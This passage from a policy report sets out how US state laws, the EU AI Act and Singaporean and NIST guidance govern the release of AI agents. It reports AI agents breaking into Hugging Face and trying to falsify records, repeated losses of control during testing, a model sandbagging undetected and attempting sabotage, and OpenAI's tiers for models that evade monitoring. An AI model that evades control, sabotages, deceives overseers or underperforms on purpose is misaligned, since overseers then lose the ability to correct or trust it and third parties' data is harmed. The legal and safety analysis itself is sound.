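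The Illinois audits are the largest difference between the states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual check by an independent third party on whether the developer has complied with the act. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Such an audit can catch a developer that skips its own tests, but it is less useful against one whose framework requires very little, because that developer can still comply fully.

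New York also requires large developers to register. From January, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. They have to provide only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not evidence that the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration has opened, and New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

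New York's rules could become stricter. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The act lets the new office write rules to implement it and mentions extra reporting and publication duties, but not technical safeguards, so a kill-switch rule might need new legislation.

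### What the state laws mean for an agent's release

California and New York require the developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties for use, and does not include giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore run a small trial with testers before it publishes anything, but it must publish the report by the time selected customers start using the model for their own work.

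The developer may have no further obligations at later stages. If it expands from 1,000 customers to a million with the same model, neither act requires a second report. A new report is due when the developer substantially modifies the model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Connecting an unchanged model to a new tool, such as a payment service, probably would not count.

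The acts affect release decisions more through the framework. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must then follow its framework, although the acts set no standard that a model has to meet before release. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to giving every new agent to 1,000 users for three months before general release. If it skips that stage, California can seek up to $1 million for the violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

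This usefully makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

These laws do not cover ordinary accidents, and neither do the developers' own frameworks. Both acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

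Even a loss of control is reportable only in some cases. It counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. Their attempts to falsify records might fall under the deception rule, but lawyers could dispute whether those attempts showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

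### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to agents in two ways. The first is through its rules for the general-purpose model behind the agent. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the model is used in a chatbot or an agent.

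A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet the duties for systemic risk. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), points out that the code's signatories commit to assessing and reducing risks both before and after a model reaches the market. The work after release matters for an agent because its users may connect it to tools that nobody considered at launch.

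The second route depends on what people use an AI system for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and a person must be able to oversee each system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Providers must keep monitoring their systems after sale.

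The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

The Act regulates some pilots, though it does not require staged release in general. Article 60 requires a formal process when a provider tests a listed high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. Bengio and colleagues mention registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal as parts of that process. A recruitment company, for example, could not test an unfinished assistant on a few hundred real applicants without following it, even if the company called the test a preview.

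### When the email assistant is high-risk

An assistant that searches mail, drafts replies and sends contracts in an ordinary office is very unlikely to be high-risk, because none of these tasks is on the list of high-risk uses. In recruitment, whether an assistant is high-risk depends on the task.

| What the assistant does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers suppliers and sends them contracts | Not high-risk | Ordinary correspondence is not a listed use |
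| Arranges interview times with applicants | Probably not high-risk | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk |
| Sorts CVs into folders by date and job title | Probably not high-risk | The same exemption |
| Ranks applicants or recommends whom to reject | High-risk | Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are listed uses |

Summarising CVs is harder to classify. The Act also exempts preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they would perform at work. A system that only repeats applicants' qualifications might be exempt, but one that also rates an applicant as a weak fit probably would not be.

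The company using the assistant can also take on the provider's duties. If it buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank applicants, the Act treats the company as the provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. A manager could make this change quickly by writing a new instruction.

These categories are a poor guide to what an agent is permitted to do. A read-only assistant that ranks ten job applicants is high-risk, which is reasonable because an unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But an assistant that can send every client file to a stranger is not high-risk, so a company cannot treat "not high-risk" as evidence that an agent is safe to release. Other laws still apply. If the assistant leaks personal data, for example, the EU's data protection law normally gives the company 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the leak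 is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### OpenAI's compliance document

Developers already had voluntary safety frameworks before these laws. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The new document serves as the company's published framework under California's act and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements.

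The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework because it uses California's thresholds for deaths and damage. It also adds a category for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition also covers a model that evades its user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

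OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers.

| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks of many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

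GPT-6 Astra would be difficult to assign to a tier. Its ability to sandbag undetected points towards Tier 2, but a sensitive monitor caught nearly all its attempts at sabotage. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. It promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further measures have reduced that risk enough, but it does not attach specific safeguards to each tier.

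The tiers also leave out access, although OpenAI takes its release plans for a model into account when choosing safeguards. The company must record why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. For an agent, a new tool or a much larger group of users would be an obvious condition to list.

California requires compliance with the published framework, so this second document may matter more in court than the Preparedness Framework, even though the latter is stricter in places. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would not necessarily violate that requirement, but OpenAI could still face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

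### Federal review before release

The United States appears to have no general federal law requiring government review before a developer releases a model or an agent. California and New York would let a developer follow a future federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state has approved the federal standard as at least equivalent.

The US government can still influence a release in other ways, as it did with its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Developers also give government agencies early access for testing. This testing can reveal serious faults, but the developer decides what to do about them unless the law lets the agency block the release.

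### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has gone further than most governments in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which asks organisations to keep checking after release that an agent "works as expected". The checks should cover changes in the agent's environment as well as in the model. The authority has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, Summer Yue's agent, and recommends a kill switch that runs separately so the agent cannot tamper with it.

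A second Singaporean agency, GovTech, assesses risk by what an agent can do. Its *Agentic Risk and Capability Framework* groups abilities into thinking, interacting with people and systems, and carrying out operations. This suits the email assistant better than the EU's list of uses, because letting the assistant send mail would change the assessment even if its purpose stayed the same.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. Its general AI risk framework calls for organisations to set minimum performance levels and risk thresholds, and to review them before explicitly deciding whether to deploy. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked on tests for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and advises testers to keep changing their attacks. The center has also asked companies for information on agent security, and NIST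 plans further reports on security controls. Most of this work is preparation for standards and does not yet give companies a finished test for their assistants.

The Singapore Consensus turns similar ideas into a release principle called validated deployment. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the main AI developers. Bengio and colleagues write that agents need release criteria suited to their autonomy, the sensitivity of their field and the range of things they can do. The criteria should cover updates and withdrawal as well as the first release.

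Under the principle, the agent's developer builds realistic tests, the company deploying the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and outside evaluators check that the agent meets the criteria. The company deploying the email assistant cannot rely entirely on the developer's test results, because only the company knows which client files the assistant will be able to open.

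One of the report's examples comes from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which calls its approach "progressive autonomy deployment". Agents begin with mandatory human oversight, and the system automatically reduces their autonomy when it detects a security event. This applies the principle of staged, reversible release to permissions. The principle does not specify how many clean trials justify a new permission or how many leaks should end one, so a company could adopt it sincerely and still choose a very weak test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that testing and deployment have fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's life.

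### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Developers may be liable for inadequate safeguards even where no law prescribes those safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

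The complaint's title page cites two older and broader laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. These laws may fit the incident better than SB 53. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

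The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. The order to change its practices could matter more than either penalty, because a judge could then decide which safeguards OpenAI needs before it runs a test.

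OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He pointed to its published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new system for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general.

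The first part of this defence could help OpenAI, because it is harder to argue that OpenAI fell below a reasonable standard if no developer knows how to prevent such behaviour. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because OpenAI should have foreseen a danger that every lab has identified. Its later improvements are relevant to whether a court needs to order more, but less relevant to whether its safeguards were adequate in July.

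The case is at an early stage, and as of early December the court does not appear to have ruled on any of Bonta's accusations, which he repeated in a newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If the state wins on public nuisance, developers could be liable for running dangerous agents without adequate safeguards, whatever they had promised. If it wins only on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, a developer could reduce its legal risk by making fewer claims about its safeguards, without making its agents any safer.
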